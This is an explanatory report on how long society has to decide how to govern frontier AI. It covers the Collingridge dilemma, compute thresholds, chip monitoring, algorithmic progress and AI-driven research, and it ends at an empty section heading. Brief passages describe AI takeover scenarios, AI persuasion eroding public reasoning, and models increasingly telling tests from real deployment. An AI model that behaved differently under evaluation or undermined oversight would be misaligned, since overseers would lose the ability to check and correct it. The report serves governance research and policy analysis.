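# How long society has to decide how to govern advanced AI

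## What a decision window is, and when it opens and closes

Governments, companies and international bodies are choosing how to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. The choices range from limits on training new systems to taxes on the wealth these systems produce. People who study the subject disagree about how long society can put these choices off. Some expect that once the effects of advanced AI are plain, there will be little or no time left to choose. Others expect the effects to unfold over decades, slowly enough for institutions to govern them as they appear.

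Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to avoid human extinction from advanced AI, thinks the window is short. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide that they want to, and that they may be unable to tell when that happens. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University suggest a longer window in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its transformative effects to take decades, and think that people can stay in control of it without drastic intervention.

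### The Collingridge dilemma

The disagreement is a new case of an old problem in technology policy, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time people know the effects, other technologies depend on it and would have to change too. At that stage, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology, made much the same observation in 1980. He wrote that society has the most freedom when it first introduces a technique, and that equipment, investment and habit then remove that freedom. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) applies this passage to early US hearings on AI.

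Collingridge also proposed a remedy, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma and seldom engage with the rest of his argument. He had little faith that better forecasting could show what a new technology will do, so he wanted decisions that people could correct once they proved mistaken. Such decisions have a low "control cost", his term for the cost of correcting a mistake. They are also insensitive to error, which means that people discover a mistake quickly and lose little from it. They keep other technical options open so that society does not come to rely on a single one. Where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because society loses less money if it abandons them.

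One of Collingridge's cases was electricity supply. Planners who fear a shortage forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks sound. A system of many small plants gives up economies of scale, but planners can change course partway through. Collingridge found that nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle had long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, and he argued that these features made errors slow and expensive to fix.

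Frontier AI has some of the same features. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that fixing a problem after deployment disrupts operations. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, which isn't possible with a network of power stations.

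Some writers doubt that the dilemma is as strict as it sounds. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that it is a dilemma at all. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) traces it to human decisions and institutions, which people can redesign. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, offers a more useful correction by treating knowledge and control as separate conditions that vary from one issue to another. It says risks are harder to manage when they come from diffuse and weakly defined capabilities, which describes general-purpose AI well. But if knowledge and control vary separately, there can also be a period when society has enough of both.

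### Opening: how much understanding is enough

The decision window is the period in which decision-makers understand AI's effects well enough to choose and their choice can still change the outcome. It opens when they reach that understanding and closes at a point of no return, after which nobody can prevent a given outcome. In the worst case that Collingridge's dilemma allows, the point of no return comes before the understanding, so society never gets to make an informed choice that could change the outcome.

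How much evidence is enough depends on the measure. A duty to report accidents does little harm if it turns out to be pointless, so modest evidence can justify it. A ban on training larger models does a great deal of harm if the danger is imaginary, so it needs stronger evidence. The same evidence can therefore be enough to open the window for a reporting rule but not for a ban.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", the AI form of Collingridge's problem. AI systems quickly become more capable, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues say evidence is slow partly because tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and models have become better at distinguishing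 tests from real deployment. Developers also keep much of what they know about training data and internal evaluations private.

Legislation also adds a delay. Major laws usually take years, while the best systems improve markedly from month to month, so the understanding of the technology behind a rule can be sound when legislators draft it but outdated by the time it takes effect. For example, some existing rules apply once a model's training compute (the amount of calculation used to build it) passes a threshold. Developers have since found that they can also raise a model's abilities by letting it calculate for longer when it answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken such thresholds.

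The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's version in two ways. Collingridge worried that technologies become entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues worry that regulations do too. The evidence dilemma also involves two degrees of harm from waiting. The 2026 edition warns that delay could leave society vulnerable. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) went further and warned that delay might "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly. A vulnerable society suffers harm while it waits but can still act afterwards. The window has closed only when mitigation has become impossible, and much writing about urgency doesn't distinguish between the two.

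*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, responds to the dilemma by addressing some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.) Later evidence may show that the worry about a deferred risk was unfounded, or suggest a new approach to it. For severe harms, the paper rules out waiting for conclusive evidence, although it concedes that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. It also expects few large, sudden jumps in capability so long as developers increase their inputs steadily. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive governance instead: institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they do not know, monitor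 the results and revise the rules. This is close to Collingridge's own remedy and, like it, works only for mistakes that people can discover and repair in time.

### Closing: the point of no return

The end of the window is harder to see than its beginning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argues this in the post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He thinks people who plan around AI should ask when those trying to reduce the risk will lose the ability to reduce it much, instead of when AI systems might gain political control of the world, as they tend to. He believes this loss could happen years before any visible milestone, such as a doubling of world economic output in four years.

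He offers three scenarios. In the first, a laboratory has built a superhuman system and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Rival laboratories are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. The takeover might be years away, but nobody can now stop it. In the second, many narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, and they earn so much money that political opposition to slowing them down is too strong to overcome. In the third, AI is good at persuasion but not yet very capable at anything else, and it has so damaged public reasoning that no government will take the risk seriously.

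These thought experiments don't estimate how likely any of this is, but they show that the window can close in quite different ways. In the case of the confined system, competition and missing technical knowledge close it. The profitable systems are an example of the entrenchment Collingridge described. In the persuasion case, decision-makers lose the capacity to understand the danger, so the window may never open for them.

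Kokotajlo quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on threats to humanity's survival, reasoning the same way about climate change. Its effects arrive long after their causes, so the date that matters for planning is the last one on which action still helps.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, an objection that bears on every claim about a closing window. For example, we can't say when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball until we know how strong a net is available. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that his definition already refers to a particular group of people with a particular amount of influence. The commenter was not satisfied, and thought that influence declines continuously, with no single date at which it ends. Another reader suggested, half seriously, that if nobody can make AI safe, the point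 of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage might still have kept quiet about his computing machine.

Kokotajlo's main point still holds despite the objection, since on either account influence can run out before anything dramatic happens. But the objection does show that saying the window closes in 2030 is incomplete without saying for whom and for which measures.

### Three things called a window

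Writers on AI policy use the word "window" for three periods, which can fall at different times. In the first, control is technically feasible: a government that wanted to restrain AI could find the necessary chips, monitor large training runs and catch evasion. In the second, society can still undo an arrangement without giving up more than it is willing to. Once it can't, the arrangement has reached lock-in. The third is the policy window, the political scientist John Kingdon's term for a short period when a law can pass because attention, an available proposal and political will coincide.

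Nothing in the technology prevented the UK Parliament from regulating frontier AI in the years after ChatGPT's release, but no policy window opened. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how the release, in late 2022, raised alarm about advanced AI. The government set up an AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023, but did not regulate the development of frontier AI. A new government won the 2024 election on a promise to do so, but had passed no such law when the paper was written. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still lists no frontier AI bill.

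In the opposite case, a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of a dangerous model, and a disaster follows. Public attention would be intense and a law might pass within weeks, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and he classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

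A decision can also remain reversible after a law passes. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the idea that society has only one shot at regulating AI, because people can change the rules they have made. They admit that legislators leave rules in place more often than they revisit them. They discuss the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission announced it would revise before the Act had come fully into force. The revision took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *The National Law Review* (July 2026), and postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Several civil society groups that had campaigned for the Act saw the revision as a threat to hard-won protections.

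Barnett's paper makes a similar distinction. It lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint and grades each by how easily they could recover it. Barnett grades the influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspection as reversible. He grades algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, as almost impossible to reverse. These grades are one researcher's judgement, but the pattern is plausible, since a government can change its mind about inspectors but can't make researchers everywhere forget a method. Some political barriers are also hard to remove. Barnett grades society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, although governments may still have the technical means to restrain it. Officials could switch off a data centre that hospitals and banks rely on, but they probably wouldn't because of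 the harm it would cause.

### A window for which decision?

A halt to frontier AI, a national safety law, rules for AI in hiring and a scheme to share AI's economic gains are all ways to govern AI, but they have different decision windows.

The global halt is the most demanding option. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in capability and preserve access to current, safe applications. Barnett's version would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move AI chips into monitored data centres and let states verify one another's compliance. It would be far easier to prevent a dangerous model than to contain one, so most of the window lies before such a model exists. A halt would also take a long time to arrange, because rivals have to agree.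 *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* (Shen) argues that rivalry between states worsens the Collingridge dilemma, because governments restrict trade and data in the name of national security and so learn less from one another's experience of regulation.

Halting AI development involves two decisions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own research separates building an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, from using it. MIRI favours building it and thinks that the world should then probably use it for a long halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls the first step "building the brakes". It finds the case for having brakes quite strong, and says the hard questions are whether restraint would be feasible and desirable in practice. Building the off switch has to start early because it is slow. Governments can wait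 for better evidence before deciding whether to use it, provided that it works by then.

A country can pass a national AI safety law without any foreign government's consent. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in the UK, and Parliament could create one this year or in five years. A later law would give no protection in the meantime, but the window would close only if irreversible harm occurred first. A UK law would have limited reach whenever it passed, because the UK has neither the United States' direct influence over the industry nor the European Union's power to shape markets.

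Rules for AI in hiring come closest to what Collingridge wanted. Evidence about biased software accumulates case by case, and an employer who finds that a screening tool rejects good applicants unfairly can drop it. A House of Commons committee raised concerns about bias in AI systems in 2016, and later governments asked existing regulators to police AI at the point of use. Delay harms the applicants whom a faulty tool turns away in the meantime, and a later rule seldom compensates them, but the next parliament can still act. The exception is a tool that employers have reorganised recruitment around. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* warns that AI in high-stakes sectors can embed problems before anyone has fully recognised them.

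The window for deciding how to share AI's economic gains is perhaps the last of the four to open, since nobody yet knows how large the gains will be or who will receive them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect inequality to be among the likely downsides, as with earlier technologies. Legislatures can rewrite taxes and benefits at almost any time, so advances in chips or algorithms need not close this window. But if a few firms or investors receive most of the gains, they may also acquire enough political influence to block redistribution, much as profits block restraint in Kokotajlo's scenario of AI spread through the economy. How long society has to decide therefore depends more on who holds power than on how fast AI improves.

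### Usable time

A simple accounting identity brings the dates together. It is an illustration, and the years in it are invented:

**usable time = closing date − date of understanding − lead time**

Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it work, including legislation, staffing and engineering. Suppose that decision-makers first understand the problem well enough in 2029 and that the measure takes six years. If the window closes in 2035, they must decide in 2029, with no time to deliberate. If it closes in 2055, they have twenty years to deliberate. If it closes in 2033, they would have needed to decide by 2027, two years before they understood the problem.

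| Closing date | Usable time with a lead time of six years | Usable time with a lead time of three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | −2 years | 1 year |
| 2035 | 0 years | 3 years |
| 2055 | 20 years | 23 years |

Research that brings understanding forward from 2029 to 2026 adds three years of usable time, the same as passing laws three years faster or postponing the closing date by three years. The two camps would add time in different ways. Barnett wants governments to preserve their ability to act, which postpones the closing date. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy, which brings understanding forward.

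Some of the preparation can also be done before the danger is understood. If officials complete four of the six years of preparation by 2029, two years of work remain, and a window that closes in 2035 leaves four usable years instead of none. The preparation is wasted if the danger never appears, so the case for starting early is strongest when the preparation is cheap or useful for other purposes.

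None of the terms in the identity is a single known number. Understanding grows gradually, and a safety researcher, a minister and a voter reach it in different years. The closing date depends on who acts and with what means, as the falling ball shows. The average usable time is also a poor guide to how long a government can deliberate. If closing dates of 2035 and 2055 are equally likely, the average usable time is ten years. But a government that deliberated for those ten years would decide in 2039 and have its measure working in 2045, ten years too late if the window closed in 2035.

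## Whether governments will keep the technical means to restrain AI

The closing date is the hardest term in that identity to estimate. For one decision, whether to restrain frontier AI, Barnett argues that it may be near. He does not call for a halt today. His case that governments could lose the option of one has four premises:

1. Restraint depends on limiting large training runs, because a dangerous model is much harder to control once somebody has built it.
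2. Such limits work only while AI chips are concentrated and traceable, and while dangerous models need a great deal of compute.
3. Both conditions are eroding.
4. Governments cannot undo some of the losses.

Barnett concludes that governments should take fairly cheap steps now to keep the option open.

### Why training is the point of control

A developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can then run it on only a few. Inspectors looking for forbidden training can therefore concentrate on a small number of very large sites, but to find forbidden use of a finished model they would have to watch small clusters everywhere. Developers also routinely make many copies of a model during training, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that all of them have been deleted.

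The regime Barnett has in mind follows the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that only monitored sites received new chips. They would also restrict research that raises general-purpose capabilities or makes it easier to train a model across scattered sites. Governments would need many of the same measures for milder aims, such as slowing development or requiring particular safety techniques, because each state would still want assurance about what its rivals were training.

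Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help someone build a model that could, or be modified to do either. This broad definition brings the closing date forward because governments must also stop the first model able to speed up AI research, which may need much less compute than the first model able to cause mass harm by itself.

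### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett sorts his fifteen ways of losing the option into four groups.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including longer computation when a model answers | Training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions | None |
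| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can run without human help | None | None |
| Political feasibility | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence |

The losses in the first column are all of knowledge or software, while most in the last column are political choices. Governments can reverse these choices, but the effects may be permanent. Barnett lists states' refusal to accept verification as a direct cause of dangerous models. A government might drop its objection to inspectors within a year, but by then a rival could have trained a model that nobody can verifiably delete.

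Barnett admits that no reliable indicator precedes the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict before training what a system will be able to do, or how to tell whether a model could drive dangerous AI development by itself. He takes this as a reason to act early, but it also means he can't say when the window will close. Someone could have made the same argument in 2016 or could make it in 2046. To show that the window will close soon, he needs evidence about how fast the conditions for restraint are eroding. Of these conditions, researchers have tried hardest to measure the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

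### How quickly a compute threshold could fail

A hypothetical example shows what is at stake in that measurement. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 1,000 times more compute than the largest unmonitored cluster can supply. Suppose also that algorithmic progress divides the requirement by the same factor, *r*, every year. Then:

**years until the gap closes = log(1,000) ÷ log(*r*)**

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (*r*) | Years until the gap closes | Years if every gain takes twice as long |
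|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The last column shows what governments would gain if restrictions on research halved the pace of progress. The starting gap of 1,000 is invented, but an error in it matters less when progress is fast. If the true gap were 10,000, governments would have another 2.1 years at the threefold rate but only about seven more months at the sixtyfold rate.

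Barnett gives 3 to 60 times a year as the range of published estimates. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tried dozens of statistical models and found that a wide range of rates fitted the data. They counted only pre-training, the initial phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, and not later refinements. The middle figure in the table, six times a year, is the top of the range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

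The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from MIRI, where Barnett works. Its author studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains made after pre-training. For each of several levels of ability, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. On a weighted average of the lines, the compute requirement falls sixtyfold each year, halving every two months. The median line gives a sixteenfold fall. He expected a fall of about twentyfold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At twentyfold a year, the gap in the example closes in 2.3 years.

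Other researchers also find fast progress but doubt their own numbers. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". An estimate requires each model's training compute, its release date and a measure of its ability that stays useful for years. Developers often keep training compute private, and models soon reach the top of the scale on most tests. Researchers are left fitting lines to a handful of points, which has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found that the training compute needed for a given ability fell by 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but it describes the method as quite unreliable.

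These estimates may also be unsuited to Barnett's purpose, because he needs to know how fast progress helps someone with little compute, and most of the data come from developers who were rapidly acquiring more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing innovations from small models one at a time. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms raised efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain, or no more than about 1.5 times a year. The largest gains came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as compute grows.

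At 1.5 times a year, the gap in the example would last about 17 years. But that rate probably doesn't apply to the clusters a treaty would leave unmonitored, because the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, roughly a hundredth of what $1,000 of computing could buy in 2021. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to runs of 10^23 operations, the rate rises to about 2.2 times a year, according to Epoch AI, and the gap would close in 8.6 years. That is a 100,000-fold extrapolation, and it leaves out most gains from better data, which Ho thinks account for much of recent progress.

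One source of better data is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation lets small developers catch up quickly while leaders keep advancing. A treaty that stopped anyone from training the larger model would remove this shortcut. The measured rates may therefore overstate how fast a threshold would erode under a treaty, although some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

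I put most weight on rates of about 2 to 20 times a year. The thousandfold gap lasts ten years at the slowest of these rates and a little over two years at the fastest.

 

Running a trained model also takes less compute over time, which matters for containing a dangerous model after its release. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) starts from an estimate that the compute a trained model needs to reach a fixed score on a science test falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Tadepalli pools this with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers the rate to a factor of about 2.5 a year, and notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Systems that do AI research themselves could speed up gains in both training and running efficiency.

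### How long verification takes to build

Governments would build the means of enforcing the threshold in the years before it fails. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits on AI chips and grades how ready each is. The mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature, including meters built into chips to count calculations and cryptographic records that would let an inspector check how a developer trained a model.

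Ansari estimates that the most critical mechanisms would take 6 to 8 years or more, with 18 months to 4 years for leading chip firms to develop them and another 4 years for the new chips to spread widely enough. In the example, a government that started today would finish at about the time the gap closed if algorithms improved threefold a year, at least two years late if they improved sixfold, and more than four years late if they improved sixtyfold. If research restrictions halved the sixfold rate, the government might finish just in time.

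Ansari sets a second deadline, because governments can insist on new features in chips only while a few manufacturers dominate the market. Ansari expects that leverage to fade between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough. They and the readiness grades rest on one researcher's reading of the published literature, and chip firms or intelligence agencies may have made undisclosed progress.

The long lead time applies to restraint that lets companies keep using their chips for permitted work while rival states confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model. Cruder methods are available sooner. Ansari rates physical inspection and coarse monitoring of electricity use as deployable now, and software that checks a chip's location as a near-term prospect. Barnett notes that, as a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. They would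 lose the economic benefits of existing AI, and the loss would grow as society came to depend on it. Governments that delay the engineering may therefore still be able to halt AI development, but with much greater economic losses.

### The governance window in *Meek Models*

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, derive a temporary window from diminishing returns to compute. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6 times a year. Both benefit as algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient each year and hardware provides 1.4 times more computation per dollar. The model measures performance by loss, which is a system's average error in predicting text:

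**loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7**

Here *C* is effective training compute, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable error. The big spender pulls ahead at first but soon has little avoidable error left to remove, while the small spender is still improving quickly, so the gap between them widens and then shrinks. With these numbers, the gap peaks a little over three years after the two start at the same level. Under an older scaling law with slower returns to compute, it peaks after about ten years.

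Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage, when only a few organisations have the best models, a "governance window". Regulators can target their rules at those organisations, which can learn to handle powerful systems safely before everyone has them. The period also lets a small group accumulate power. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that faster investment by a safety-minded organisation might help, because it would give more time to study dangerous capabilities before they spread. Barnett's argument implies the opposite, because he considers the creation of a dangerous model itself a loss that governments can hardly reverse.

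Barnett's threshold depends more on what the small developer can do than on how far it trails the leaders. In the model, the effective compute that $1,000 buys grows about 3.9-fold a year, which would close a thousandfold gap in roughly five years even if the leaders stopped investing.

*Meek Models* assumes the same rate of algorithmic progress for large and small developers, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the same three researchers wrote with others, suggests that large developers gain more. If so, the window lasts longer. *Meek Models* also assumes that AI learns from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether the model holds for systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, or in contests where a small advantage decides the winner. They found that cheap-to-run commercial models were catching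 up with the best ones, but the comparison closest to their model of training was inconclusive.

### Chips are still concentrated

The hardware condition is holding up better than the compute threshold. Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, and that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end chips. New ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. He therefore thinks governments could track new chips considerably more easily than those already sold.

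His concern is the absolute number of chips outside the large data centres. A treaty could account for 95% of the world's chips and still fail if the other 5% were enough to train one dangerous model. Smuggling and legal sales both add to that number. Barnett cites a Reuters report from May 2026 that the United States had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Experts disagree about how soon China could make its own advanced chips. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key segments and another that its latest chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

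Barnett would have governments preserve their position in five ways:

- Find existing stockpiles of chips, enforce export controls, and require new chips to report their location. Small buyers would mostly rent computing through the cloud instead of owning chips.
- Keep chip manufacturing concentrated by controlling exports of the equipment.
- Pay for research on chip monitoring, or require manufacturers to develop it.
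- Make developers report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and protect employees who expose dangers. Governments could add outside audits or resident inspectors.
- Begin exchanging information between the United States and China, to build the trust that mutual inspection would need.

He describes the costs as relatively small. That is plausible for reporting and research, but less so for controls on who may own chips. Ansari warns that location checks and remote controls would give chip-producing states power over infrastructure in other countries, which those countries are likely to resist. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic study which found that overly strict export controls can push a rival to develop its own industry faster, which would end the concentration the controls were meant to protect.

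### Restricting research

Governments can regulate the people and organisations that produce algorithmic progress, so the rates in the example are not fixed. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so it would be hard for a state to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. A cap on training runs might itself slow algorithmic progress, because the largest gains that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found depend on growing compute. However, Ho observes that AI systems improved over the year before his post without much growth in training compute.

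Limits on AI research are harder to verify than limits on chips. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, but researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not admit inspectors to classified laboratories. Limits on research would also interfere with ordinary scientific work in ways that counting chips does not.

In September 2026, the economist Robin Hanson argued against regulation on the grounds that control would have to keep widening. He estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years. As costs fall, more countries and firms can afford AI of any given power, so a regulator trying to control AI of that power has to supervise more of them. Suppose inspectors ignore clusters of up to 100 chips. If the compute needed for a given level of AI power fell threefold a year,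 they would have to lower the limit to about 33 chips after one year, 11 after two, and a single chip after a little more than four to keep the same margin of safety.

Hanson expects such a regime to spread from specialised chips to ordinary computers and much other software, because no clear line separates AI from other computing. He thinks it would in effect require a world government. He also doubts that a pause would end soon, because people mostly learn to control things by working with examples, which a ban would remove. He accepts that a severe enough danger could justify even an unreliable and damaging remedy.

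Barnett's paper doesn't discuss Hanson, but it suggests a reply. Hanson's figure describes how quickly existing abilities become cheap to use. If a treaty prevented anyone from training a dangerous model, there would be no such model to run more cheaply, and research restrictions could slow the fall in training costs. Falling costs would then be a reason to act early, while regulators need to supervise only a few large sites. Barnett also recommends building the capacity for restraint now, so governments could decide later whether using it is worth the downsides Hanson identifies.

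The reply works only for a while. Research restrictions are themselves an example of the expansion Hanson predicts, and if they slow progress without stopping it, the regime must eventually widen or lapse. Such restraint is therefore easier to defend as a way to gain a limited number of years than as a permanent arrangement.

### Governance that does not depend on compute

Much of AI policy would still work if governments lost these technical means. Barnett says his measures may not directly apply to regimes based mainly on legal liability, or on companies reporting the results of their own safety frameworks. Ansari finds that domestic regulators can already use cloud providers' records, licences and control over access to cloud computing. A rule about hiring software applies to employers who use the software, no matter how little compute the developer needed.

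Some ordinary laws use compute thresholds, and these will need revision. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models, while algorithmic progress allows increasingly capable models to stay below it. Legislators can change the threshold or regulate models by what they can do. Gundlach and colleagues suggest data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as other targets.

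Barnett's short window therefore applies to high-assurance restraint, which means preventing anyone, anywhere, from building a dangerous model. Liability and reporting rules do not require the same control over the world's chips, but they leave developers free to build the model, and compensation does little good after irreparable harm.

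## Whether AI that builds AI could cut the time to months

Most of the rates and lead times given so far in this report come from a period when people did nearly all AI research. AI systems now do some of it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. If this happened fast enough, developers could fit years of progress into months. Once governments understood what AI does, they might then have too little time to pass a law before losing the ability to choose how to govern it.

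### The argument from speed

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year developers get about ten times more work out of each unit of computing and have about 2.5 times more computing to run their models on. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little to research, but once AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

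Extra research effort brings diminishing returns because researchers find the easy ideas first and duplicate one another's work when many work at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that the world would make a century of technological progress in ten years if research effort grew about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly doubled every year. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer scale up training, but AI's contribution to research still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years. Under their model, that would produce more than 300 years of progress.

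MacAskill and Moorhouse see a roughly even chance that AI research on software alone would keep accelerating progress, but this scenario doesn't require such runaway self-improvement. Their case depends more on AI matching human researchers, which they think likely within two decades, and on whether thinking can replace experiments. One objection is that drug trials and laboratory equipment do not multiply with the number of AI researchers. They reply that AI could design better experiments, simulate others and advance quickly in fields such as mathematics that need few. But in a footnote they try a model in which extra researchers run out of useful work sooner. The ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress only about thirteen times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear.

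If AI speeds up its own development, society will have less time to decide how to govern it, because human decisions do not speed up to match. Had the Cuban missile crisis moved ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Institutions also keep fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be one reason it met to consider a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results.

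### Which decisions can wait for better AI

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that there is little to decide now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree for some decisions but not others. The argument is that other preparations will not matter if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, turns out to be uncontrollable, and that if it does what people want, it can help them solve the remaining problems.

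| Task | Can it wait for better AI advice? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | AI would soon overtake the early work |
| Preparing for nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, when AI can help |
| Stopping a small group from seizing power with AI | No | The group could entrench itself using less advanced AI, then control the later systems |
| Setting norms for autonomous weapons and outer space | No | Early rules tend to last; the main space treaty has stood for nearly 60 years |
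| Agreeing to share power and benefits | No | Rivals have most reason to agree before they know who will win |
| Building institutions, training officials and choosing leaders | No | These take years, even with excellent advice |

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a state would rather be sure of 20% of the world's power and resources than take a 20% chance of having all of them. This gives it a reason to accept the sharing agreement before the outcome is known, but not once it has won. Similarly, legislatures can rewrite taxes after AI's gains appear, though perhaps with less support.

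Their reasons vary in strength, since the length of a term of office is known but the timing of nanotechnology is not. Officials can influence how soon AI advice becomes useful to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend revising procurement and secrecy rules now, because civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best public models in 2025.

### How fast task horizons are growing

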